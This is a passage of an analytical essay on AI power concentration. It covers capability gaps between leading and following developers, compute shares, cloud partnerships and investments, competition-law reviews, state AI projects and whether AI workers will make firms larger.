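The gap in general ability has hardly changed. On Raschka's measure, Meta's Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind when it came out in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in early 2025, and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in the summer of 2026. In hacking, the gap narrowed until mid-2026 and may have widened since, though differences between AISI's and Epoch AI's tests could also explain the change.

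Followers are probably more than three months behind. *How far behind are open models?* compares results from 17 tests and puts the gap at four to six months on tests whose questions are public but eight to ten months on private ones. The public tests may understate the gap because developers can train for them, on purpose or by accident. A model can also be further behind in some abilities than in others. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, found that Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, was about as good at hacking as a closed model from February 2026 but had the overall ability of one from December 2025.

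The gap between countries has usually been larger. According to Epoch AI, American developers have made every frontier model since 2023, and Chinese models have been an average of seven months behind, with a range of four to 14 months. Since Kimi is Chinese, Raschka's figure suggests China has recently been closer than usual.

All these figures measure how long ago the leader was at the follower's current level. As scaling01 points out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, that can differ from the time the follower will need to reach the leader's current level, which is the calendar lead that mattered to Kokotajlo. Raschka's scores show how large the difference can be. Closed models took 84 days to gain the 14 points between Ergo's level and Kimi's, but on December 3 the leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, was 31 points above Kimi. At the pace closed models kept over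 the summer, Moonshot would need about six months to reach Claude Fable 5.2's level, although it seems to be only three months behind.

### Rivals at the top

The largest closed developers' models are closer to one another in capability than open models are to any of them. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared the top score on Epoch AI's general index in October. Google's best model was closer to the top than it had been since February.

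The computer scientist Scott Aaronson recounts in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) that Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs of VP ≠ VNP on November 23. VP versus VNP is an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem and had been open since the late 1970s. The proofs show that computing the permanent, a number calculated from a square table of numbers, takes impractically many additions and multiplications when the table is large. Because both companies' AI systems could prove this, they must be fairly close in mathematical ability.

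The two companies may not be as close as the shared date suggests, because companies choose when to publish. One might have had its proof for weeks and released it only when the other announced a result. Or it might have worked harder on the problem after hearing that a proof was possible. We also can't tell from the date how much computing or human help each proof took, how the companies compare outside mathematics, or how far behind smaller developers are. They might be months away from a similar result.

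### What the public gap hides

Raschka notes that developers may have reached a given score earlier with private models. While Astra was still unreleased, OpenAI wrote that the model's early test results were too strong to rule out OpenAI's "Critical" level for hacking, at which a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. A comparison of public models that day would not have included Astra.

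Followers have private models too, so the real gap differs from the public one when one company waits longer than the other before release. Suppose the public gap is three months. If the leader holds its best model back for three months and the follower releases its own after two weeks, the real gap is five and a half months.

The gap in compute is much larger than the gap in ability. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) studied one of China's largest AI data centers, which Huawei built in Inner Mongolia. They estimated how much power the buildings could use from the cooling units visible in satellite images, and which chips were inside from Huawei's sales. They concluded that the operating chips were equivalent to about 81,000 Nvidia H100s, a common yardstick for AI chips. That is about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's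 data center in Tennessee and the largest in the world. The estimate is rough, with a range of 36,000 to 141,000, or 3% to 12% of Colossus 2. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that the site will reach 141,000 H100 equivalents in early 2028, about an eighth of what Colossus 2 has now.

The national figures are similar to those for the one site, which could be unrepresentative. About 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that Huawei's chips provide about 4% as much total computing power as Nvidia's. The figures for China leave out the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, and their use of those chips is why the new licensing rule could hurt them so much.

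Having only a tenth of the leader's chips has set followers back just months so far, because imitation takes far fewer resources than discovery. The same shortage could set them back much further once AI does most AI research. A follower that stole or copied the leader's best model but had a tenth of its chips could run only about a tenth as many AI researchers, so it could catch up and then quickly fall behind again.

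### A short lead can be a large one

Hacking shows how much AI models can improve in a few months. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a 32-step attack on one of AISI's simulated company networks. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours for the same attack. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon matched it, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*.

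On December 1, AISI reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* that both of these newer models had broken into a far better protected network in every run they completed. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never done so. Neither network had active defenders, and a setup error gave the newer models some extra access, so a well-defended company might still keep them out.

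The two results are about eight months apart. A follower that was seven months behind in hacking in December would have had roughly the abilities of May's best models. It could have beaten the easier network some of the time, but presumably never the harder one.

Much of the improvement came in a single step between two OpenAI models, Sol and the later Astra. In Irregular's tests on real software and hardware, reported in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges and 39% of the hard ones, while Sol solved 14% and 17%. Neither solved any in the hardest category. When progress comes in jumps like this, a follower can look close one week and far behind the next, even if it hasn't slowed down.

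A trailing rival would still be dangerous. Bogaart and colleagues describe a controlled test in which the open-weight model GLM 5.3 used security fixes that had not yet reached users to build working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser, for about $1,000 each. A leader with better hacking tools might break into a rival's networks more easily than the rival could break into the leader's, but the leader wouldn't necessarily be safe from retaliation.

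### If leaders stop selling

For more than two years, developers with far less compute have repeatedly matched the leaders' public models within about two to six months. This is good evidence for Hanson and Christiano's view that rivals stay close when companies sell what they make. No company has come near the kind of lead Kokotajlo feared, and the largest American developers keep overtaking one another.

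But for most of this period, leaders have sold their best models to almost anyone. Epoch AI warns that they could instead keep them for themselves or for chosen customers. In April 2026, Anthropic gave only selected partners access to Mythos Preview. If that became normal, followers would have no new answers to train on and might not even learn what had become possible. They could still hire staff, make their own discoveries and try to steal, but these methods are slower or less certain.

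Withholding AI models from sale would hurt some rivals much more than others. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have the chips and researchers to keep making progress without copying each other's outputs, while Chinese and open-model developers depend more on imitation. The likely result is a small group of American companies, rather than a single one, pulling away from everyone else. Competition within the group gives each company a reason to keep selling, but that reason would disappear if they agreed to stop or their government made them.

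If leaders stopped releasing their best models, the usual measurements could become badly misleading. Raschka, AISI and Epoch AI mostly compare followers with models that the public can use. Followers would gradually catch up with the last models released, so the measured gap could shrink to nothing while the real gap grew.

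## How partnerships, acquisitions and state projects join developers together

Several developers with equally good AI can keep one another in check only if they are independent. Google's Gemini models compete with Anthropic's, yet Google owns about a seventh of Anthropic and rents it chips. Microsoft owns about 27% of OpenAI and has also promised money to Anthropic. If ties like these let one company or government direct several developers at once, five developers might amount to only two or three independent powers.

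### How a cloud partnership works

Amazon, Microsoft and Google run the three largest cloud businesses, which rent out computing in their data centers. A young AI developer needs more computing than it can afford. In a cloud partnership, the cloud company buys a stake in the developer, and the developer promises to spend much of the money on the cloud company's computing.

Suppose a cloud company invests $10 billion in a developer, which spends $8 billion of it on the company's cloud. If that computing costs the company $5 billion to provide, it gives up only $7 billion for a $10 billion stake, and it can report $8 billion of new sales. In effect, it pays for most of its stake with computing. The deal is less of a bargain when chips are scarce, because the company could have sold the same computing to someone else.

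In January 2024, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, ordered five companies to provide information about such deals. The FTC's *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) covers Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. FTC staff use the term "circular spending" for the money that developers spend back on their investors' cloud services. Google had invested $2.55 billion in Anthropic, which had promised to spend at least $3 billion on Google's cloud. One cloud company wrote internally that it would recover the cost of its equipment even if the developer ran out of money, because it could resell the computing or use it itself.

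The cloud companies got more than shares and sales. OpenAI agreed in 2019 to use only Microsoft's cloud, and Microsoft built a supercomputer that only OpenAI could use. At least one developer couldn't release a new model on its own service before offering it on its partner's cloud. Some partners saw the developer's weekly revenue, placed their engineers on its teams or planned to use its models' answers to train their own.

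Two of the internal documents suggest opposite effects on competition. In one, a cloud company described its partnership as a "bridge" until its own model could compete, so the deal was helping to create another competitor. In the other, a cloud company's executives agreed at a meeting that it made no sense to pay for their own generative AI as well as their partner's, which would mean one fewer competitor. The FTC removed the names, so outsiders can't tell which deal either document refers to.

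### Microsoft and OpenAI

Microsoft had invested $13.75 billion in OpenAI by late 2024 and had rights to its technology. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said in 2023 that Microsoft could continue the work alone if OpenAI disappeared.

Since then, OpenAI has gained more freedom from Microsoft. In an agreement that Microsoft (2025) announced in October 2025, OpenAI promised to buy another $250 billion of computing from Microsoft, but Microsoft gave up its right to the first chance to supply more. In April 2026, Microsoft (2026) announced that OpenAI could sell its products through any cloud. Microsoft keeps a licence to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, but OpenAI can now license them to others. OpenAI will pay Microsoft a share of its revenue until 2030, up to a fixed total. Microsoft also kept its 27% stake, according to The Next Web's *Microsoft drops its exclusive licence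 to OpenAI's technology*.

The licence would make it harder for OpenAI to build a secret lead alone. The October agreement gave Microsoft rights even to models OpenAI used only for its own research. Those rights last until 2030, or until a panel of experts confirms that OpenAI has built artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly meaning AI that can do most work as well as people. Until then, Microsoft would share in any lead OpenAI built in private. Afterwards, OpenAI could keep its best research models from everyone, including Microsoft. The April announcement doesn't mention this clause, so the companies may have changed it.

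Two companies that shared the best AI would have a harder time hiding it than one company would, but they could also do more with it. Microsoft could combine its data centers, Windows and Office with whatever OpenAI invented. If they acted together, the two would be more dangerous than OpenAI alone. Microsoft also has a large financial reason to want OpenAI to win.

Microsoft also depends on OpenAI. In the quarter to September 2026, OpenAI brought it $10 billion, about 11% of its revenue (Bishop, 2026, *Bigger than Bing or Xbox*). OpenAI accounts for about 70% of Microsoft's AI revenue, according to Corden (2026, *"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI*). Microsoft could threaten to withhold computing from OpenAI, but carrying out the threat would reduce its own revenue.

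### Amazon, Google and Anthropic

Anthropic avoided relying on one partner by taking money from companies that compete with each other. Fortune (2026) reports that Amazon invested about $8 billion from 2023, then another $5 billion, and has committed up to $20 billion more. Google's parent, Alphabet, has pledged up to $40 billion, according to Parameter. In November 2025, Microsoft promised up to $5 billion and Nvidia up to $10 billion, according to *Anthropic IPO Preview*.

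Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, describes contracts that let Google tie $30 billion of this money to revenue targets. The chip company Broadcom has agreed to accept up to $42 billion in debt from Anthropic instead of rent for chips. The debt normally grows by 9% a year in interest, so any part Anthropic left unpaid would double in about eight years.

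The table shows what the main partners own and what the developers have promised to buy. The stakes in Anthropic are projections for just after its November stock-market listing and come from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026). Anthropic's minimum purchases come from Sean's *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (2026).

| Partner and developer | Partner's stake | Promised purchases |
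|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and OpenAI | about 27% | $250 billion, on top of earlier promises |
| Amazon and Anthropic | 14.7% | at least $110.0 billion by April 2036 |
| Google and Anthropic | 13.7% | at least $121.3 billion by July 2033 |
| Microsoft and Anthropic | up to $5 billion invested | at least $44.9 billion by June 2033 |

Anthropic's commitments to the three cloud companies are only 31% of its total commitments. On November 2, 2026, it disclosed $895.4 billion of future commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026) notes that $213.8 billion of this is conditional or can be cancelled. Eight days later, Anthropic raised the total to $900.9 billion. About half is due before the end of 2030, and some payments run to 2045, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch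 to 2045* (2026).

According to the November 2 figures, $69.8 billion of these promised payments falls due within a year, slightly more than a year of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter pace. Anthropic had $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments, so it could pay for now. But if its sales stopped growing, it would still owe Amazon and Google their minimum payments, whether or not it used the computing.

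According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its main business partners, including Amazon and Google, hold shares that generally carry no votes. A company owned by Anthropic's seven founders has 50.1% of the votes on most matters, while a trust whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic chooses most of the board. This arrangement protects Anthropic's independence but leaves a few people with a great deal of power over a leading developer.

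Debt could give the partners influence that their shares don't. If Anthropic couldn't pay its suppliers, it would have to ask them for more time, and in return they could demand votes, access to unreleased models or first claim on its chips. That would most likely happen in an AI slump, when few other buyers could afford to rescue it.

Part-ownership also weakens competition a little. Suppose a customer is worth $100 of profit to either Google or Anthropic. If Google wins the customer from Anthropic, it gains $100 but loses about $14 through its shares in Anthropic. It may also lose some rent on chips that Anthropic would have used. Google still has a good reason to compete, but a weaker one than a company with no stake.

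### Buying the team instead of the company

A big company can also buy a developer outright. Google bought DeepMind in 2014, reportedly for more than $500 million, and that team now builds Gemini. American companies must report large takeovers to the government before completing them, which gives officials time to object.

Since 2024, big companies have often hired a startup's founders and best researchers and licensed its technology instead of buying the company. FTC staff list Microsoft's deal with Inflection in March 2024, Amazon's with Adept in June and Google's with Character.AI in August. Google reportedly paid $2.7 billion, and Character.AI co-founder Noam Shazeer became one of three people leading work on Gemini. Inflection's former chief executive now runs Microsoft AI.

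Companies soon used the same method in larger deals. In June 2025, Meta paid about $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, which prepares training data, and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead Meta's AI work. In December 2025, Nvidia licensed technology from the chip designer Groq and hired its founder, in a deal reportedly worth $20 billion.

An existing partnership can affect a takeover. OpenAI planned to buy the coding company Windsurf for about $3 billion in 2025, but the deal fell through, reportedly in part because Microsoft's contract with OpenAI would have given Microsoft rights to Windsurf's technology. Google then hired Windsurf's leaders and licensed the technology for about $2.4 billion.

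These deals may remove fewer competitors than they seem to, because a startup that couldn't pay for its next model might have closed anyway. But its researchers could then have joined another small developer or started their own. When the same few companies keep hiring researchers from such startups, newcomers find it harder to build a team that can catch up.

In February 2026, SpaceX bought all of xAI, the developer of the Grok models, paying in shares. The deal valued SpaceX at $1 trillion and xAI at $250 billion. Elon Musk already controlled both companies, so no independent competitor disappeared. But the merger combined a leading AI developer and its data centers with rockets and a worldwide satellite network in one company under his control.

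SpaceX also rents computing to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month under an agreement that runs to May 2029, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. Musk's company is therefore helping a competitor of Grok run its models. The $15 billion a year gives SpaceX a strong reason to continue, but either side can cancel.

### What competition authorities have done

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) has examined four of these deals and blocked none. UK merger law applies only when a company gains at least "material influence" over a business that passes certain size tests.

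In the Inflection case, the CMA decided in September 2024 that hiring a team and licensing its know-how could count as a merger. It let the deal stand because Inflection had been a weak competitor. The same month, it found that Anthropic's British business was too small for the law to cover Amazon's investment. In November, it found that Google hadn't gained material influence over Anthropic. In March 2025, it decided that Microsoft had influenced OpenAI since 2019 but had not gained control of it.

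Under the size test, a merger review can come too early. Anthropic's British sales were too small to meet the test in 2024, but by the third quarter of 2026 the whole company was taking in $17 billion. An authority that waits for a developer to become important may find it already tied to its partners by years of contracts and shared engineering.

The FTC study didn't lead to a ruling on whether the American partnerships were legal, and FTC staff said judging their effect on competition would take a much wider inquiry. The staff warned that the deals might tie up scarce chips and researchers, make it harder for developers to change clouds, and give the investors secrets their rivals lacked. Ferguson (2025), then an FTC commissioner, dismissed these warnings as speculation in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*. He thought AI might be the biggest challenge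 yet to the dominance of the large technology companies, but he also wanted the FTC to stop those companies from taking control of their challengers.

Competition law focuses on harm to customers, so a partnership could pass its tests and still give one group dangerous abilities.

### Whether the partnerships created rivals

Anthropic's history illustrates the case for the partnerships. In 2023, OpenAI and Microsoft took most of the money spent on generative AI. Anthropic needed billions of dollars to compete with them, and Amazon and Google supplied much of it. Without those investments, the leading developers might well have been OpenAI and a few technology giants that could pay for chips with revenue from their other businesses.

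The partnerships probably made it harder for other companies to get computing power. In a document that the FTC obtained, a cloud company wrote that a few large customers were getting steep discounts and using too many of its scarce chips. Another document, from 2023, describes a growing number of startups that a cloud company couldn't serve. A partnership can therefore create one strong challenger while leaving less computing power for several smaller ones.

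So far, the evidence favours Ferguson's view that developers can challenge their backers. OpenAI began with one exclusive cloud partner and can now use any provider. Anthropic buys computing power from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX, and the biggest investors among them have no ordinary voting rights in the company. If the partners were steadily taking control, these contracts should have become more restrictive as the developers grew more valuable.

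But a developer that is free to sign with another cloud company may still be unable to switch quickly. Programs written for Nvidia's chips may not run on Google's or Amazon's without a lot of work, and a developer can't replace a large data center in a week. A cloud company that suddenly withdrew its computing could set a developer back, even if the developer had three other suppliers. During a fast takeoff, a delay of a few months could be enough for the developer to lose the lead.

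The partnerships also make it harder for a leading developer to keep its model secret. When a developer sells through several clouds, copies of its model run in data centers that other companies own. Thieves then have more sites to target, and partners have more chances to notice what the developer is doing. One company is therefore less likely to hold a hidden advantage, though the partnerships could help a group of American companies that shared the secret.

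Several partners would have to work together to turn today's ties into joint control. Amazon, Google and Microsoft compete for the same cloud customers, and each would gain if the others drove a valuable developer away. A government could overcome that rivalry by ordering all three to do the same thing.

### State computing programmes

Governments are building or sponsoring AI data centers, and they control them to varying degrees. China's "East Data, West Computing" programme, begun in 2022, directs data centers to regions with cheap power. One of its sites is Horinger, where Huawei built a large data center. The state chooses the regions and helps supply land and electricity, while competing companies do much of the building and develop the models.

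The European Union wants public and private investors to build large computing centers that European companies and researchers can use. In November 2026, the European Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, said the Commission planned seven of them for about €30 billion. That is roughly half of what Anthropic alone owes for the coming year, so the programme could help European developers get started but wouldn't enable them to match the leaders.

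Gulf states have money and energy but depend on American chips. In May 2025, the United Arab Emirates and the United States announced a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi, and OpenAI agreed to help build the first part. The US government decides how many advanced chips can go there. Abu Dhabi's state-backed fund MGX has also invested in OpenAI and xAI, and Singapore's state investment fund, GIC, helped lead a $30 billion investment in Anthropic in February 2026. A minority stake gives a foreign government a share of the profits and perhaps a chance to make its views heard, but American law would still determine what the company could export.

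The United States relies mainly on private data centers. Its Genesis Mission, launched in November 2025, connects the national laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data and brings in private developers as partners. This gives the state more expertise and makes the companies more useful to it, but the companies remain separate.

### One national project

In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, went much further and recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AGI. Such a project could range from a large public contract for several companies to a merger of all of them under government command. Kokotajlo's scenario, in which a company persuades the US government to pool the country's chips, is close to such a merger.

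A project that pooled all the American chips would immediately have about seven times as much computing power as all of China, judging by each country's share of new AI compute since 2022. It could also stop American developers from racing one another and leave them with one model to protect instead of five.

Merging AI developers into a single government project would be a poor way to keep power divided. Today, officials can ask one developer to check another's claims, and researchers who object to what their employer is doing can join a competitor. After a merger, Congress and the courts would depend on the project's own experts to explain what its AI could do. Unlike the leaders of a private company, the project's leaders would have a claim on the state's police and soldiers as well as the best AI.

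An American state project might also alarm other countries. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that rivals would see an American race for AI dominance as a threat and might sabotage it. If they did, the project could end the separation between American developers without giving the United States a secure lead. A project run by several countries might cause less alarm, but it would need rules to stop its strongest member from taking it over.

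A government can get some of the benefits of a merger without one. It could require each developer to protect its models, report dangerous abilities and accept government inspectors. The developers would still have their own staff, chips and reasons to expose one another. These rules wouldn't slow the race between them much unless the government also limited the pace of development.

### When the government wants a company to change course

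The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon shows how much pressure a state can apply without owning a developer. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military wouldn't use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers it considers a danger to military systems.

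The courts have disagreed about whether it could do this. In August 2026, a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for what Anthropic had said. In September, an appeals court voted two to one to uphold another designation, made under a different law. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, but the ruling still stood in mid-November.

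The government's argument has some merit. An army that relies on a company's AI needs to know that the company won't change or disable it during a war. A developer that could do so would have some power over the state, which is what people who fear a corporate takeover want to prevent.

The same pressure could remove a useful check on the state. If developers learn that refusing surveillance work can lose them government business, fewer will refuse. Competition makes this worse because a government can take work that one supplier refused, to protect the public, to another supplier, although having several suppliers also protects ordinary customers from unfair refusals. A law against certain uses would bind every supplier and be much stronger than one company's conditions, provided that courts could still enforce it.

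Governments can also try to influence research before anyone sells the results. In early December 2026, The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause research on cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments secret. Any further work would go to a small team that coordinated with the agency. The companies had already told the government about weaknesses their AI had found. In a joint statement on December 5, they announced no pause but said they had restricted access to the findings.

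The request could be a sensible precaution, since criminals or hostile states might use a published weakness before anyone could fix it. The companies' response suggests that they can still refuse at least part of what a powerful agency asks. But the NSA breaks codes as well as protecting them. If all such research went through a team that worked with the agency, the NSA could learn how to read other people's messages long before they knew their encryption had failed.

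## Whether AI workers make all firms larger

Even if several AI developers stay independent, power could concentrate among their customers. Most of the world's output comes from companies that will use AI without building it. If AI workers let a bank, a retailer or a mining company keep growing without becoming less efficient, a few firms might take over each industry, or one firm might take over most of the economy.

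### Why firms stop growing

A café chain that buys its bread needs someone to find a reliable bakery, agree on a price and check the deliveries, while one that bakes its own needs someone to hire and supervise bakers. In the 1930s, the economist Ronald Coase explained the size of firms by comparing these two costs. According to his theory, as summarised by the business school IMD, a firm grows until doing one more job itself costs as much as paying an outsider to do it.

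Supervision gets harder as a firm grows. Managers have limited attention, details disappear as reports pass upward, and staff look after their own careers. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that much useful knowledge is also local and short-lived. A shopkeeper may know about a half-empty lorry or spare stock that nobody at head office has heard of. Hayek was criticising central planning of a whole economy, but large companies have the same difficulty.

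In *An Economy of AI Agents*, Hadfield and Koh (2025) suggest that these obstacles come from human limitations that AI may not share. AI workers can exchange information almost instantly, and developers could train them not to shirk. A firm could also use its AI workers' records to improve all of them at once, so the largest firm might learn fastest. If the same AI became useful in many industries, the economy might switch quite suddenly from many specialised firms to a few that do almost everything.

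### Moving decisions to head office

*AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) uses a mathematical model to show how AI could weaken Hayek's argument. In one example, the manager of a café that belongs to a chain can put effort into learning what her neighbourhood likes to eat. She has more reason to learn this if she owns the ovens than if the chain does, because she can then still profit from the knowledge after a quarrel with the chain. As long as the knowledge exists only in her head, the business does better when she owns the equipment.

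AI could get the knowledge out of her head. Software can learn what customers want from sales records, transcripts and sensors, and head office can combine this with what it knows about every other café. In the model, central ownership is sure to be better when

λ > (N / K) × (1 + α × (N + 1) / (N − 1))

N is the number of cafés, and K is the number head office can follow closely enough to direct. λ is how many times more a manager's extra effort is worth when head office coordinates her café with the others. α is the share of the return on that effort that she could earn without head office. The table shows results for 100 cafés with α at 20%.

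| Cafés head office can follow | Value of λ above which central ownership must win |
|---|---|
| 10 | 12.0 |
| 50 | 2.4 |
| 100 | 1.2 |

A head office that can keep track of only ten of its 100 cafés needs very large gains from coordination to be sure of doing better than independent owners. If AI lets it keep track of all 100, a gain of just over 20% is enough. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig therefore predict larger firms, more concentrated industries and less freedom for local managers.

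The model explains why a chain might own its cafés, but not why two rival chains would merge. It also assumes that managers can cooperate only through head office, which rules out independent cafés that share an AI purchasing system. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that knowledge could also move outward from head office. If AI makes a chain's methods easy to copy, a single café could use them without joining the chain.

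### Forty years of earlier evidence

Most of their evidence is about how firms used older computers. In the 1980s, Mrs. Fields Cookies used a system at headquarters to tell each shop when to mix dough, call in extra staff and hand out free samples. Walmart linked its stores to headquarters by satellite from 1987, and central managers decided what each store would stock. American retailers with fewer than 100 employees took more than half of retail spending in 1982 but about a quarter by 2017. The four largest firms' share of retail rose from under 15% in the 1970s to over 40%.

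These examples fit the prediction, but computers were only one cause. Investors were also buying small businesses and combining them into chains. Across the whole American private sector, the share of the four largest firms in an industry has risen by five to eight percentage points since the late 1990s. This is a modest change after decades of rapid progress in computing, and most industries still have several large competitors.

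Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also list conditions that favour local decisions. AI may handle common situations well but rare ones badly, and people may still be better at reading a face or doing delicate work by hand. A machine on Mars can't wait for instructions from Earth. Privacy law can stop a company from pooling its data, merger law can stop it from buying rivals, and people may insist on a human judge or pilot. They expect most of these exceptions to cover a shrinking share of the economy as AI improves.

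However, a local decision doesn't require a local owner. A chain could put a copy of the same AI manager in every café, where it would react immediately to local events and report what it learned to head office. Slow communication then wouldn't help keep the cafés independent.

### Copying the best manager

*What fully automated firms will look like*, an early 2025 essay by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, takes this idea much further. Ege Erdil, who co-wrote Epoch AI's case for broad automation, helped develop the essay. A firm with one brilliant AI engineer could run thousands of copies and pay only for the computing. It could also copy a whole team that works well together. Google could replace its 30,000 middle managers with copies of an AI chief executive, and a central version would learn from all of them. Patel thinks it might be worth spending $100 billion a year on computing for that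 central version, because a single good decision could earn billions.

Being able to copy workers would remove one of the main reasons excellent companies don't come to dominate the economy. A successful company today can't copy itself, because its habits and skills belong to particular people. If those people were software, the company could start a second version of itself in another industry.

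Dwarkesh is only 25% sure that automated firms would work roughly like this, and doesn't think a single "gigafirm" is inevitable. A company that plans everything internally still needs an outside test of its plans, which profits and losses provide. If it supplied all its own steel, software and transport, it couldn't use market prices to work out which of these it was supplying badly. It could set up competing departments and give more money to the successful ones, but somebody would still have to decide what counted as success.

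### When more workers stop helping

Copies are cheap, but they also have to work together. Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), in *Organizing Intelligence*, separate workers' skill at their tasks from their ability to coordinate. In their main example, each worker in a firm of m workers produces

L × e^(1.75m / (1 + m)) × (1 + m)^(c − 1)

L measures skill. The middle term is the gain from dividing up the work, which is large at first and then levels off. The last term depends on coordination, c. If c is below 1, the time lost to meetings and misunderstandings eventually outweighs the gains from adding more workers. Output per worker is then highest when the firm has 1.75 / (1 − c) − 1 workers.

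| Coordination (c) | Best number of workers |
|---|---|
| 0.75 | 6 |
| 0.95 | 34 |
| 0.99 | 174 |
| 0.999 | 1,749 |
| 1 or more | no limit |

Workers' skill doesn't affect the best size for a firm. If AI workers became ten times better at every task but no better at coordinating, each firm would produce ten times as much with the same number of workers. Rapid progress on tests of coding or mathematics is therefore poor evidence that firms will employ more workers.

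Once c passes 1, a larger firm always produces more per worker, and in a big enough market giants do nearly all the production. The size of the advantage depends on how far c rises above 1. If c is 1.01, a very large firm that grew a thousandfold would produce only about 7% more per worker, and a smaller competitor could make up for that by knowing its customers better. If c is 1.1, the same growth would double output per worker, and few competitors could survive.

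AI agents don't seem to have reached this point. Imas and colleagues cite 2025 research in which teams of agents failed at 41% to 87% of their tasks, and adding agents made performance 39% to 70% worse on plans whose steps had to be done in order. Models have improved a lot since then, but agents that train together still tend to end up working separately. In September 2026, OpenAI's Noam Brown credited coordination between agents with less than 10% of recent breakthroughs, even though developers now run thousands of agents on a single mathematical problem.

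Copies of an AI also share the same weaknesses. In the same example, a team of three coders and three writers produces nearly three times as much per person as a team of six coders. A mixed group of people can therefore outperform copies of an AI that is better than any one of them. An AI firm could avoid this problem by running several specialised models, though these might work together less well than exact copies.

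### What small firms gain

AI could make it cheaper both to do work in-house and to buy it from other firms. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025), in *The Coasean Singularity?*, expect AI agents to lower the cost of finding suppliers, talking to them and writing contracts. In Coase's theory, whether firms grow depends on whether the cost of doing work in-house falls further than the cost of buying it.

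Suppose a café chain can do its own accounts for $100,000 a year or pay an outside firm $90,000, including the cost of choosing and checking that firm. If AI cuts both costs by $60,000, the chain still saves $10,000 by hiring the firm. But if AI-generated fraud adds $15,000 to the cost of checking, the chain will do the accounts itself. Noahpinion's *Will AI make companies outsource more, or less?* warns that AI can invent a supplier complete with a website, reviews and satisfied customers. It predicts many one-person businesses alongside a few enormous companies that can establish trust internally.

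AI workers may make firms larger in some industries but not in others. *The Headless Firm* (2026) predicts that AI will favour large firms where the necessary knowledge changes slowly, as in logistics and manufacturing. Where it changes quickly, a specialist firm can retrain its AI once and serve many clients, while a big company has to keep rewriting its old, interconnected systems. Broad automation could therefore produce giant factories while small firms continue to design what the factories make.

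Small firms could also rent the same AI workers as big ones. A neighbourhood café might hire the AI manager that runs a national chain, at a similar price per hour. The chain would keep its brand, its buildings and its private data, but it would lose the advantage of better managers.

Copying could also make success harder to protect. A rival that stole a company's AI workers and their instructions would get something close to the whole organisation, far more than it could get today by hiring ten of the company's managers. Patel expects private data and trained models to become a firm's main protection, since anyone could copy workers with equivalent general skills. A firm that guarded its data and models well could expand very quickly, but one leak could create several equally good competitors.

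### What the recent data show

The latest figures suggest a shift towards firms with fewer people. Noahpinion reports a study by Kim and Koning in which new companies built around AI had about 25% fewer employees than similar companies. It also cites research by the payments company Stripe that found businesses with no employees had grown more in industries that use more AI. But one-person businesses have been spreading since 2008, and the recent surge in new American businesses began during the pandemic, before AI agents were very useful.

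Employee counts are also a misleading measure of a firm's size when software does the work. A company with ten people and a thousand AI workers might sell more than a rival with 500 people. According to Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, firms that invested heavily in earlier computing grew mainly in sales, not staff, so a fall in employee numbers would be consistent with their prediction.

The ten largest American companies made up about 38% of the stock market's value in 2025, twice their share in 2010. Share prices reflect what investors expect companies to earn, and several of the ten sell AI or the chips it runs on, so this is weaker evidence of concentration than it appears. It is too early to settle the question with data. Imas and colleagues find no big effect of AI on market structure so far, although startups have become leaner and demand for experienced managers is steady or rising.

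### What one firm would need

A firm would need advantages that carried over from one industry to the next to absorb much of the economy. For example, being the largest café chain would have to make it better at mining copper. Its AI workers would also have to keep coordinating well and following the same instructions as their numbers grew into the millions.

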